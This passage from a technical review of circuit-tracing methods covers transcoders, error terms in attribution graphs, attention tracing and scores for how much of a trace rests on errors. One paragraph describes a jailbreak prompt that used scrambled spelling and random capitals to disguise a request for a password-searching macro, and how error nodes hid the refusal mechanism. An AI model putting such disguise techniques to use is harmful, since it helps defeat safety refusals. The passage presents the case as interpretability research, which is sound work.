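parameters, compared with $2NdL$ for per-layer transcoders. The ratio is $(L+3)/4$, which is about 5 for 16 layers and 21 for 80. Ameisen and colleagues compared CLTs with per-layer transcoders that had the same number of features, so their CLTs had about five times as many parameters. Some of the advantage may come from that.

In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a CLT for Llama-3.2-1B with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers. By the formula above, it has about 20 billion parameters, compared with roughly 1 billion in the model. Training on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs. 8-bit rounding and compression reduced the storage needed for activations from about 20 terabytes to about 4. The rounding introduced a reconstruction error of 12.5%.

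The greater risk is that a CLT skips steps that the model actually takes. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this with a hand-built network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The inputs are +1 for true and −1 for false. The first layer has four neurons and the second has one, $i$, which gives the answer:

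$$e=\text{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f=\text{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g=\text{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h=\text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

$$i=\text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

A CLT trained on all 16 possible inputs reconstructed both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Its first-layer features formed a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly to the second layer's output.

The difference appears when someone changes an intermediate value. If $a=c=1$ and $b=d=-1$, then $e$, $g$ and $i$ are all 1. Halving $e$ in the residual stream halves $i$ in the real network, but in the CLT $i$ stays at 1. An experiment that injected an error between the layers would therefore make the CLT look more robust than the network it replaces.

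The usual sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts because it applies a single tanh to all of a feature's decoder vectors together. When the constant $c$ and the activation are both 1, the penalty is $\tanh(2)\approx 0.96$ for one feature with four decoder vectors of length 1, and $4\tanh(1)\approx 3.05$ for four separate features with one such vector each.

Evidence that this happens in trained language models is indirect. A CLT for GPT-2 small often had more than three times as many active features in its first layer as in later ones, while jointly trained per-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers. In two public CLTs, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the more a feature relied on writing to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93.

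The choice of approximation can also change the explanation of a behavior. Per-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B contain features for lists of present-tense verbs, which help the model continue the text of a common software license. Changing these features' activations also changed the verb forms the model predicted in an invented license, so the features aren't specific to the memorized text. A CLT for the same model had no equivalent features and suggested that the model recalls the license word for word. Nobody knows the true circuit, so the per-layer explanation could be the wrong one.

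Two changes might weaken the incentive to skip steps. One is to penalize each decoder vector separately, though this had little effect on where active features were concentrated in an informal trial on Qwen3 models. The other is to let features write only to nearby layers. In an 80-layer model, a window of five layers would reduce the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to 390, but a feature could still skip steps within its window.

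### Training on the model's output

Reconstruction loss penalizes errors equally in every direction, even though later layers amplify some directions and nearly ignore others. End-to-end training instead inserts the dictionary into the model, runs all the later layers, and penalizes the change in the next-token distribution:

$$\mathcal{L}=D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{orig}}\,\Vert\,p_{\text{repl}})+\lambda S$$

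where $S$ is the sparsity penalty. For a small error $\varepsilon$, let $B$ be the Jacobian from the dictionary's layer to the logits, so that the logits change by about $B\varepsilon$. Then

$$D_{\text{KL}}\approx\tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon^{\top}B^{\top}\left(\text{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}\right)B\,\varepsilon$$

where $p$ is the original distribution. An error costs nothing if it doesn't change the logits, or if it raises them all equally. The dictionary can therefore make large errors in directions the output ignores and use its features where they matter. This fits the long but mostly harmless errors that Lee and Heimersheim found in end-to-end SAEs.

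The extra compute goes to running the rest of the model forward and backward at every training step. An ordinary dictionary can train on stored activations alone, which Draye and colleagues found more efficient once each activation is reused several times.

It takes less compute to train mostly on reconstruction and add a short stage of output matching. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained small corrections for pruned neurons in 10,000 steps on 128-token sequences, with both reconstruction error and KL divergence in the loss. Some output-related targets work less well. When Draye and colleagues directly optimized the share of an attribution graph's influence that comes through features instead of error terms, training was unstable and the results were noisy.

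Joint training with propagating errors reduced the accumulated error in the four-layer model of Bushnaq and colleagues, but the transcoders appeared to offset each other's errors. The recursion shows how this can happen. After two layers,

$$e_2\approx(I+\hat{J}_2)\,\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2$$

The total error is zero if $\varepsilon_2=-(I+\hat{J}_2)\varepsilon_1$, no matter how large the two errors are. Reconstruction loss still penalizes both errors in this case, but output loss penalizes neither.

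Such compensation is a problem for tracing because a feature that corrects an earlier transcoder's mistake has no counterpart in the original model, though it may not matter for predicting the model's output. Keeping a reconstruction term in the loss limits compensation, and training each dictionary separately prevents it.

### Using the model's own neurons

A researcher can also keep an MLP's strongest neurons and drop the rest. If $S$ is the set of neurons kept for a token, the new error is the missing part of the sum:

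$$\varepsilon=-\sum_{i\notin S}a_i w_i$$

where $a_i$ is a neuron's activation and $w_i$ is its output vector. Each kept neuron is still the model's own function of its input, so its slope is exactly right, which is not guaranteed for a transcoder feature.

Ameisen and colleagues found that pruned neurons did worse than transcoders on both reconstruction and output matching. Shabalin and Piotrowski reproduced this in Gemma 3 4B, then showed that a simple correction changes the result. They treated a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate features, kept the strongest, and adjusted their summed output $y$ with one trained matrix and a bias:

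$$\hat{y}=W_{\text{recon}}\,y+b$$

The correction matrix has about 6.6 million entries per layer in Gemma 3 4B, compared with about 1.3 billion parameters in a transcoder with 262,000 features. It let neurons achieve lower KL divergence than transcoders despite reconstructing less accurately, and this advantage held across other models. Adding a learned path from the MLP's input improved the reconstruction but not the KL divergence.

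The correction was trained partly on KL divergence, so some of its advantage may come from that training rather than from the neurons. Giving the transcoders the same final training stage would show how much of the advantage does.

The earlier Jacobian results used uncorrected neurons, so that training can't explain them. Most of the transcoders' Jacobian match came from features that copy neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, these features made up more than half of feature activations in late layers but almost none in early layers. In one training setup, many of the other features stayed close to their random starting directions.

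Initializing the encoder from neuron directions instead raised the share of features that resembled a neuron from 11% to 92% and made reconstruction only slightly worse. A useful next test would be whether it also improves the Jacobian match.

Neurons are a poor choice for some very specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to each of 1,500 two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature fired most strongly on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron almost never did. Neurons did better in Gemma 4 26B-A4B, succeeding in 20.1% of cases. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many small MLPs and uses only a few for each token. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend against transcoders for such models, because a transcoder should have at least four times as many features as the MLP has neurons.

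The number of neurons needed also grows with the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss that Tigges and colleagues had measured in one model. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number per token grew about twentyfold. The largest model needed about 4,600 neurons per token in every layer. A readable trace keeps far fewer, so it needs a learned correction or has a larger error.

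Shone and Dunlap give another reason to use neurons. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network, which makes it easier to compare contributions from different depths without a cross-layer dictionary. But they also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, even though the neurons involved represent related concepts. A trace that keeps only the strongest few may therefore leave out much of how the model recalls the fact.

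Neurons may also be harder to interpret than transcoder features outside language models. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, three chess players rated how consistently each unit responded to one kind of position. On a five-point scale, neurons averaged 2.05 and transcoder features 4.15.

### Decomposing the weights

Bushnaq and colleagues' method, adversarial parameter decomposition, keeps the original network and splits its weights into parts. It writes each weight matrix as

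$$W=\sum_c U_cV_c^{\top}+\Delta$$

Each part reads the input along one direction, $V_c$, and writes along another, $U_c$. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can separate concepts in superposition. Adding the remainder $\Delta$ to the parts gives exactly $W$.

To explain the model's behavior on one input, the method scales each part by a factor $m_c$ between 0 and 1, where 0 removes it. If we leave $\Delta$ in place, the error in the matrix's output is

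$$-\sum_c(1-m_c)\,U_c\,(V_c^{\top}x)$$

With every part switched on, this error is zero for any input $x$, including inputs altered by earlier errors. The Jacobian is also exact, because the model's nonlinear functions stay in place too. No choice of active features makes a transcoder equivalent to the MLP.

Errors appear only when the method switches parts off. Training therefore looks for a set of parts where each input needs only a few, and removing any combination of the others preserves the output. The "adversarial" step searches for the partial removals that change the output most.

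The adversarial search makes it harder to miss errors that cancel each other out. Suppose removing part A raises a logit by 1 and removing part B lowers it by 1. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a test that always removed them together would miss the problem. The search can expose it by removing A alone.

This may be why the decomposition behaved consistently under all three test protocols. Consistency is its advantage, since the best transcoders trained on clean inputs raised the loss less than it did when tested on clean inputs. The evidence so far comes from one four-layer model, and nobody knows how the errors from removed parts build up in a deep model.

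### Replacing attention as well

Adversarial parameter decomposition also applies to attention, where it finds parts that span several heads. Most traces instead hold attention patterns fixed at their values for the prompt. This avoids a source of approximation error but leaves out why the model attended to one token rather than another.

Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the name "Aunt Sally", which appeared earlier in the text. The graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show that attention selected that word because it followed "Aunt". In a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options. It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

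The chess study replaces the attention blocks with low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, and the MLPs with transcoders. Each Lorsa feature $h$ has its own attention pattern $A^h$ and reads a single number from each square of the board. Its activation at square $i$ is

$$z_i^h=\sum_j A_{ij}^h\,(w_V^h)^{\top}x_j$$

The feature then writes one direction to the residual stream in proportion to $z_i^h$. Only a few features are active at each square, so a researcher can see which squares each one drew on. The same three players rated the consistency of Lorsa features at 3.73, slightly below that of transcoder features.

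Each layer now makes two new errors. If they are equally long and unrelated in direction, their sum is about 41% longer than either one. If they point in the same direction, it is twice as long. An attention error can also send information from the wrong position. If a head attends equally to two tokens, an error of 1 in the difference between their scores changes the split to 73% and 27%.

The chess study traces computation by subtracting one feature's contribution from the residual stream and letting the forward pass continue normally. It then measures the changes in later features and in the probability of a move. The model's own layers carry the change forward, so the replacement layers' errors don't build up, although a feature that the dictionaries missed still can't appear in the trace. A drawback of this method is that it needs a separate run of the model for every feature.

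## Building a local replacement model with error terms

Better dictionaries reduce approximation errors but never eliminate them. For a single prompt, a researcher can cancel the remaining errors by measuring each one and adding it back. This produces a local replacement model, which Ameisen and colleagues use as the basis for their traces.

### The construction

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, describe the procedure for per-layer transcoders. For one prompt, it comes down to five steps:

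1. Run the original model. Store each MLP's input and output, every attention pattern and every normalization factor.
2. Feed each stored MLP input to that layer's transcoder to get the reconstruction $\hat{y}^{(\ell,t)}$ at layer $\ell$ and token $t$.
3. Subtract the reconstruction from the MLP's true output $y^{(\ell,t)}$ to get the error term, $\eta^{(\ell,t)} = y^{(\ell,t)}-\hat{y}^{(\ell,t)}$.
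4. Replace every MLP with its transcoder, and add the error term to the transcoder's output as a constant.
5. Hold the attention patterns and normalization factors at their stored values.

With a cross-layer transcoder, $\hat{y}^{(\ell,t)}$ also includes what features at earlier layers write to layer $\ell$. The other steps stay the same. The 18-layer model has 17 MLPs, so a 20-token prompt needs 340 error terms, each a vector with the same dimension as the residual stream.

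The new model's output matches the original's exactly. The first layer receives the same token vectors in both models, and its attention block uses the same pattern, so it adds the same vector. The transcoder then receives the same input as in step 2 and produces the same $\hat{y}$, and adding $\eta$ gives $y$. The stream passed from the first layer to the second therefore matches the original's. The same reasoning applies to each later layer, up to the logits, so every $e_\ell$ in the error recursion is zero.

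This match is not evidence that the transcoders are accurate. The local replacement model would match just as well if its transcoders always output zero, because the error terms would then contain the MLPs' entire output.

In the earlier two-layer example, the transcoders fell short by 0.3 and 0.4 on the correct input, so these are the error terms. Now suppose that someone lowers the input from 1.0 to 0.8, and that the first MLP and its transcoder both respond by adding 0.1 less:

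| Model | Input | Layer 1 adds | Layer 2 adds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Local replacement | 1.0 | 1.7 + 0.3 | 3.6 + 0.4 | 7.0 |
| Original | 0.8 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 6.4 |
| Local replacement | 0.8 | 1.6 + 0.3 | 2.9 + 0.4 | 6.0 |

On the new input, the second layer's MLP outputs 3.7 and its transcoder 2.9, so the error term would need to be 0.8, but it is fixed at 0.4. The original model's result falls by 0.6 and the local replacement model's by 1.0, because an error term corrects a transcoder's value at one point but not its slope. Ameisen and colleagues found that in real models, the two models' responses to a change drift further apart with each layer.

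### Edge weights

Freezing attention and normalization at their values from the original prompt changes no values on that prompt, but it makes the connections between features linear. A researcher can then split each feature's input into separate contributions, which an attribution graph displays. The graph's nodes are the prompt's token vectors, the active features, the error terms and the most likely output tokens.

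Take a source feature $s$ at layer $\ell_s$ and token $c_s$, and a target feature $t$ at layer $\ell_t$ and token $c_t$. For a cross-layer transcoder, Ameisen and colleagues define the weight of the edge between them as

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s\le\ell<\ell_t}\left(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\right)^{\top} J^{\blacktriangledown}_{c_s,\ell\to c_t,\ell_t}\, W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, $W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}$ is the vector it writes to layer $\ell$ per unit of activation, and $W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$ is the direction the target reads. The matrix $J^{\blacktriangledown}$ is a Jacobian of the original model that connects the places in the residual stream where the source writes and the target reads. It is computed with a stop-gradient on every MLP output, attention pattern and normalization factor, which means these are treated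 as constants when differentiating.

With a per-layer transcoder, the sum has one term. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses this simpler form for Gemma 3 4B. For an error term, the vector $\eta$ replaces both the activation and the decoder vector.

Once the stop-gradients are in place, an effect can reach the target only by staying in the residual stream or by passing through attention heads with fixed patterns. $J^{\blacktriangledown}$ sums over all these routes. With 16 heads per layer, an edge across ten layers has $17^{10}$ routes, about 2 trillion, before counting the choice of token positions. Computing the sum with a backward pass takes little compute but doesn't show which heads contributed.

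A feature's pre-activation is the number it computes before applying its threshold. It is the dot product of the feature's encoder vector with the stream, after normalization by the frozen factor. The stream is a sum of token vectors, feature outputs and error terms, some of which arrive through frozen attention heads. Because every step is linear, the dot product of the sum equals the sum of the dot products:

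$$h_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t}$$

Any bias terms in the transcoders add a constant. In the two-layer example, a feature in transcoder 2 that reads the stream with weight 1 has a pre-activation of 3.0, which the graph splits into 1.0 from the input, 1.7 from transcoder 1 and 0.3 from the first error term.

The only nonlinearity left is the function that turns a pre-activation into an activation, such as JumpReLU. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 1.0 and receives 1.5 from one feature, −0.6 from another and 0.5 from an error term. Its pre-activation is 1.4, so its activation is also 1.4. Without the error term, the pre-activation would be 0.9, below the threshold, and the activation would be zero. The edge of 0.5 correctly measures the error term's contribution to the pre-activation, but removing the error term lowers the activation by 1.4.

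The threshold also hides features that other features have suppressed, because the graph includes only active ones. Ameisen and colleagues found that features for well-known people suppress "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To explain an answer about Michael Jordan, a researcher needs to know that the "can't answer" features are inactive and why. Ameisen and colleagues identified these features by comparing the prompt with one about an invented "Michael Batkin".

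Hanna and Ameisen compute the edges by running a backward pass from each target, which gives the weights of all edges into it at once. They keep at most the 7,500 most influential features. Computing a graph takes a few seconds for the smallest Qwen3 model and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter one. The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so researchers then remove the least influential nodes and edges. Ameisen and colleagues typically keep about a tenth of the nodes and lose about 20% of the behavior the graph explained. This loss adds to the transcoders' own errors.

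### Earlier use of error terms

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, had already kept reconstruction errors as nodes in a graph. They trained SAEs on the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs at every layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The SAEs left 1% to 15% of the variance unexplained. Marks and colleagues wrote each activation as its reconstruction plus an error, $x = \hat{x} + \epsilon(x)$, and treated both parts as steps in the model's computation.

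They tested the resulting circuits on subject-verb agreement, in sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like does". They set everything outside a circuit to its average value and measured how much of the model's performance remained. Circuits with fewer than 100 nodes preserved most of the performance, whereas circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 neurons to preserve half.

That comparison makes the SAE circuits look better than they are, because a single error node is a whole vector and can carry as much information as hundreds of neurons. Marks and colleagues therefore repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model, while removing the attention and MLP errors did less damage. Lieberum and colleagues' SAEs showed the same difference. A local replacement model needs error terms only for MLP outputs, but it needs one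 at every layer and token.

Dunefsky and colleagues' transcoder graphs had no error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues added them but made each one a constant, whereas in the SAE circuits each error was a function of the activation, so earlier nodes could influence it.

### Effects without causes

An error term in an attribution graph has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so any path traced backward to it stops there. In the original model, the part of an MLP's output that the error term represents depends on the MLP's input, and therefore on earlier features. The graph omits this influence, which can make an early feature look less important than it is.

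Ameisen and colleagues describe a case in which error terms hid almost the entire computation. The prompt used scrambled spelling and random capitals to disguise a request for an office macro that searches for passwords, and the model refused. The graph contained refusal features at the tokens just before the answer, but nearly all the nodes over the disguised request were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace how the model had recognized the request as harmful.

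The transcoder was probably trained on little text of this kind, so Ameisen and colleagues don't find the result surprising. It is still a serious limitation for anyone investigating attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, because these attempts often rely on unusual text.

The same problem can affect part of the graph for an ordinary prompt. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) returns to the multiple-choice question about the end of World War II. It identifies features that mark the correct option, but error nodes hid most of the input from other tokens that activated those features.

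A graph made of all the MLP neurons needs no error terms, as Shabalin and Piotrowski point out, but it has too many nodes to read.

### What the errors contain

A gap in the trace could hide the most important step in the mechanism if the errors contain features that the dictionary failed to learn, but it would hide little if they were random noise. Most of the evidence on what the errors contain comes from SAEs.

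Shi and colleagues review a study in which Engels and colleagues tried to predict SAE errors from the original activations with a linear regression. If a dictionary misses a feature that the model represents as a direction, the regression should partly predict the missing part. Across published dictionaries, it predicted the error vector with an average $R^2$ of 0.15 to 0.72, and the error's squared length better, with an $R^2$ of 0.70 to 0.95. Errors also tended to be large on the same tokens in small and large dictionaries, so they are far from random.

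Wider dictionaries had a smaller predictable part, while the rest stayed about the same size. This is what we would expect if the predictable part contained features that a larger dictionary can learn. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the fraction of variance unexplained as

$$\text{FVU} = 0.186 + 2.708\,n^{-0.317}$$

where $n$ is the number of features. By this formula, going from 16,000 features to 1 million lowers the unexplained share from about 31% to 22%, and no dictionary of this type gets below 18.6%. That floor is an extrapolation, and a different method might not have it.

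Engels and colleagues suggest that the errors are a mixture of unlearned features, dense structure that no sparse dictionary can capture, and mistakes that the SAE introduces. They separate out the SAE's mistakes by assuming that a linear regression can't predict them. If that assumption is wrong, some of what looks like missing structure comes from the SAE. Both the predictable and unpredictable parts of the error raised the model's loss in proportion to their length.

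Leask and colleagues tested for missing features more directly. They took features from a large dictionary that had no close match in a smaller one and added them to the smaller one. This reduced the smaller dictionary's squared error by about 10%, so it had missed some information that the large one captured.

Many of the missing features are probably rare. In an artificial dataset with 3,200 known feature directions, some much more frequent than others, dictionaries explained 71% of the variance but closely matched only 7% to 9% of the directions. Almost all of the matched directions were among the most frequent.

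Training on narrower data may reduce the errors. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared SAEs trained on clinical text with Gemma Scope's general-purpose SAEs for Gemma 2 9B. The clinical SAEs left smaller errors that were harder to predict linearly, which suggests that the general ones missed features they could have learned. Someone who wants to trace one kind of behavior could train a dictionary on text from the relevant domain.

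Some of the error comes from underestimating features that are already in the graph. The $L_1$ penalty used to train many dictionaries makes activations too small, so a correctly identified feature contributes less than it should. The error term makes up the difference, so the graph shows part of that feature's effect as unexplained.

Marks and colleagues eliminated a model's ability to choose the right verb form by ablating a few nodes of an SAE circuit, even though they left all the error terms in place. The error terms therefore didn't contain a complete second copy of the mechanism, at least for this simple task in a small model. They could still have carried steps that the features needed.

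Deleting an error term is a poor test of what it contains, because deletion also gives later layers an activation unlike any they normally receive. Replacing the error term with the one from a matched prompt that has a different answer is more informative. If the output moves toward the other answer, the error term carries information specific to the prompt.

### What frozen attention leaves out

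Error terms account for everything the transcoders miss, but the graph has no nodes for the computation that determines where the model attends. Models complete prompts like the earlier "Aunt Sally" example by induction, finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and copying what followed it. The graph shows the copying but not how the model found the earlier occurrence.

A word that mainly directs attention can therefore look unimportant. When Ameisen and colleagues' 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. They suspect it mostly affected attention patterns.

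Kamath and colleagues developed a way to trace these patterns. Before an attention head computes its pattern, it gives each pair of tokens a score. The query token $q$ is the one that receives information, and the key token $k$ is the one it might attend to. In the basic form of attention, the score is

$$x_q^{\top}W_{QK}\,x_k$$

where $W_{QK}$ is a fixed matrix for that head. Kamath and colleagues use SAEs to write each stream vector as a sum of features, a bias and an error, $x = \sum_i a_i v_i + b + \epsilon$. Multiplying out the two sums gives one term for every pair of features,

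$$a_i(q)\,a_j(k)\;v_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,v_j$$

plus terms that involve a bias or an error. With 100 active features at each token, there are 10,000 feature pairs, which the researcher can sort by size. The SAE errors now affect the explanation in a new way, because the error at one token multiplies the features at the other.

For "Aunt Sally", they traced two stages. At the first "Sally", some heads attended back to "Aunt" because features for first names matched features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." This marked "Sally" as the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads attended to "Sally" partly because it was a name and partly because it was an aunt's or uncle's name.

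Kamath and colleagues tested the second stage by suppressing the "name of aunt or uncle" features, but only where these heads used them to compute attention. The model stopped predicting "Sally" and gave common names for aunts instead. They had to suppress the features in 3% to 10% of all heads, probably because later heads compensated. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many.

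The method explains the scores but not the final attention pattern, which depends on how each token's score compares with the others. A head might attend to one token mainly because something lowered the other tokens' scores. The feature pairs contain this information, but a researcher has to look for it by hand.

To find out which heads carry an edge, Kamath and colleagues also had to give up the linear edges of a transcoder graph. They placed SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one attention block, and used gradients to estimate effects through the original MLPs, which brings back linearization error. They had tried dictionaries for the attention layers, but errors accumulated across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs.

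Other researchers have worked on replacements for attention. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduced Lorsa, which the chess study later used. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that combine Lorsa with transcoders. These graphs list the feature pairs that lead each Lorsa feature to attend from one token to another.

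*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) instead splits the space in which queries and keys interact into a few interpretable components. A head's attention score is high when features in the query and the key line up within one of these components.

Researchers can also change the model so that its attention is easier to trace. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains a model further until most of its attention connections are inactive. The sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than ordinary GPT-2 to account for 90% of the attribution. The trace describes the retrained model, which may not use the same mechanism as the original.

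## Scoring how much of an explanation rests on error terms

An attribution graph can contain hundreds of error terms, and a path traced backward stops at the first one it reaches. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph leads back to the prompt and how much ends at an error. Both scores depend on how much each node influences the output.

### Influence over all paths

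A node can affect the output directly and through any number of other features. To add up these routes, Ameisen and colleagues replace every edge weight with its absolute value, then divide each node's incoming weights by their sum. This gives a matrix $A$, whose entry $A_{ts}$ is the share of node $t$'s input that comes from node $s$.

The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. $A^2$ contains the total strength of all two-edge paths between each pair of nodes, $A^3$ that of all three-edge paths, and so on. The sum over all paths is

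$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

The series ends because edges only run forward through the model. The row of $B$ for an output token gives every node's influence on that token. If the graph has several output tokens, the overall influence is the average of their rows, weighted by token probability.

For example, a graph might have five nodes: a prompt token, a first-layer feature F1, the first layer's error term E, a second-layer feature F2, and an output token.

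| Node | Incoming edges | Shares of its input |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | token 2 | token 1.00 |
| F2 | F1 3, E −1 | F1 0.75, E 0.25 |
| Output | F2 3, F1 1, E 1 | F2 0.60, F1 0.20, E 0.20 |

F2 has only a direct edge to the output, so its influence is 0.60. F1 reaches the output directly and through F2, so its influence is 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.65. The error term reaches the output by the same two routes, and its influence is 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.35. The prompt token acts only through F1, and F1 has no other input, so the token's influence is also 0.65.

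The prompt token and the error term are the only nodes without inputs. Every path traced backward from the output ends at one of them, so their influences add up to 1.

### The replacement and completeness scores

The replacement score is the share of this total that comes from prompt tokens, or equivalently the share of end-to-end influence that passes only through features. In the example it is 0.65. The score describes the local replacement model, whose output is always exact, so despite its name it doesn't measure how well a replacement model predicts when it runs on its own.

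Completeness looks at one step at a time. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, define it as the fraction of each node's inputs that comes from features or tokens, weighted by the node's influence on the output. In the example, this fraction is 1.00 for F1, 0.75 for F2 and 0.80 for the output. If the output itself has a weight of 1, completeness is

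$$\frac{0.65\times 1.00+0.60\times 0.75+1\times 0.80}{0.65+0.60+1}=\frac{1.90}{2.25}\approx 0.84$$

Path length connects the two scores. Trace paths backward from the output until each reaches a token or an error term, and let $\bar{n}$ be their average number of edges, weighted by strength. With completeness $C$ averaged as above, the replacement score $R$ satisfies

$$1-R=\bar{n}\,(1-C)$$

Completeness gives the average loss per step, and replacement gives the loss over the whole path, so two graphs with the same completeness can have very different replacement scores if one has longer paths. In the example, $\bar{n}$ is 2.25, and 2.25 × 0.156 = 0.35.

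### How losses compound along a path

If every step loses 20% of its influence to error terms, a path of $n$ steps keeps $0.8^n$ of the original influence. This leaves 64% after two steps, 41% after four and 11% after ten.

Ameisen and colleagues published example graphs for their 18-layer model that show how path length can matter. They compared a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with per-layer transcoders, using 10 million features in each case. The path lengths are for the "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" prompt, and the scores are for a prompt that the model completes with "telephone".

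| Dictionary | Average path length, token to output | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 2.3 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 3.7 | 0.78 | 0.37 |

If we treat completeness as the share kept at each step, the replacement scores should be $0.8^{2.3}\approx 0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7}\approx 0.40$, which are close to the published values. But the lengths used as exponents and the scores come from single graphs on different prompts, so the match illustrates compounding but does not test it.

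The scores come from a single prompt. If Ameisen and colleagues averaged completeness as in the five-node example, the formula gives an average of about 2.0 steps for the CLT and 2.9 for the per-layer transcoders. These averages include paths that stop early at an error term, so they should be lower than the token-to-output lengths.

The same pattern appears across a set of 260 prompts. Switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the scores more than any other change in method, and enlarging the dictionaries brought large but diminishing gains.

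Per-layer graphs have long paths partly because per-layer transcoders use a new feature each time a later layer amplifies an early signal. Later layers have to amplify the signal to keep it readable as the residual stream grows.

A shorter path isn't always a better explanation. In the per-layer graph for the Copenhagen prompt, features for Copenhagen activate one for Denmark, and features for the two places then reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT graph shows none of this. If the original model does work this way, the CLT avoids some error terms by leaving out real steps, and this raises its replacement score.

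### Broken chains

A missing feature can cut off everything upstream of it. Suppose the first transcoder in the five-node example had never learned F1. The error term would then have to supply F1's output as well as its own:

| Node | Incoming edges | Shares of its input |
|---|---|---|
| F2 | E 2 | E 1.00 |
| Output | F2 3, E 2 | F2 0.60, E 0.40 |

The prompt token no longer has a path to the output, so the replacement score falls from 0.65 to 0. Completeness falls only to 0.38, because the output still gets 60% of its input from a feature. Ameisen and colleagues call this "chain-breaking".

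Real graphs usually have parallel routes, so one missing feature rarely removes all of the prompt's influence. Routes for grammar or formatting can keep the overall score high even when the route that carries the answer is broken, so it helps to check the error share of each node on the path that an explanation relies on. A path of four steps that each get 10% of their input from error terms keeps 66% of the influence, whatever the score for the whole graph.

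Error terms often block a trace. In *circuit-tracer*, the paper on an open-source library for building these graphs, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) warn that a graph may miss important mechanisms when much of its influence starts at error terms. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen, in their section of a joint report by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and colleagues, say that many graphs have too many error terms for researchers to trace the important circuits.

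### What pruning adds to the unexplained share

Researchers prune a graph before reading it, which adds another loss. Ameisen and colleagues rank nodes by their influence on the output and keep the top ones that together account for 80% of the total. They then prune the edges in a similar way, keeping 98% of the remaining influence. They score each edge by multiplying its share of the target node's input by that node's influence. Together these steps typically leave about one edge in 500.

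Removed nodes count as errors in the scores. The following values are for one graph, in which the 18-layer model completes an invented acronym:

| Share of node influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Removing the first 99 nodes, from 236 to 137, lowers completeness by only 0.04, but removing 28 nodes to go from 55 to 27 lowers it by 0.12. The smallest graph is the easiest to read, but 42% of its influence-weighted input comes from error terms and removed nodes.

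The score also depends on how researchers count removed nodes. Lindsey and colleagues add a removed feature's contribution to that of the error term at the same layer and token before taking absolute values. If the feature contributed 3 to a later node and the error term contributed −3, the two cancel and the later node appears to have no error. Taking absolute values first would give an error contribution of 6.

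A researcher can also get a small graph by training a sparser dictionary. Lindsey and colleagues tested combinations of sparser training and pruning, and found that either method alone gave worse replacement scores for a given graph size. They recommend training a dictionary with about 5 to 10 times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the excess. This probably works because pruning can select the features that matter for one prompt, while a sparsity penalty has to apply to all prompts.

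### Scores for open models

Draye and colleagues report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for CLTs trained on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Both scores are higher than those in the published examples for the 18-layer model, but the models and prompts differ.

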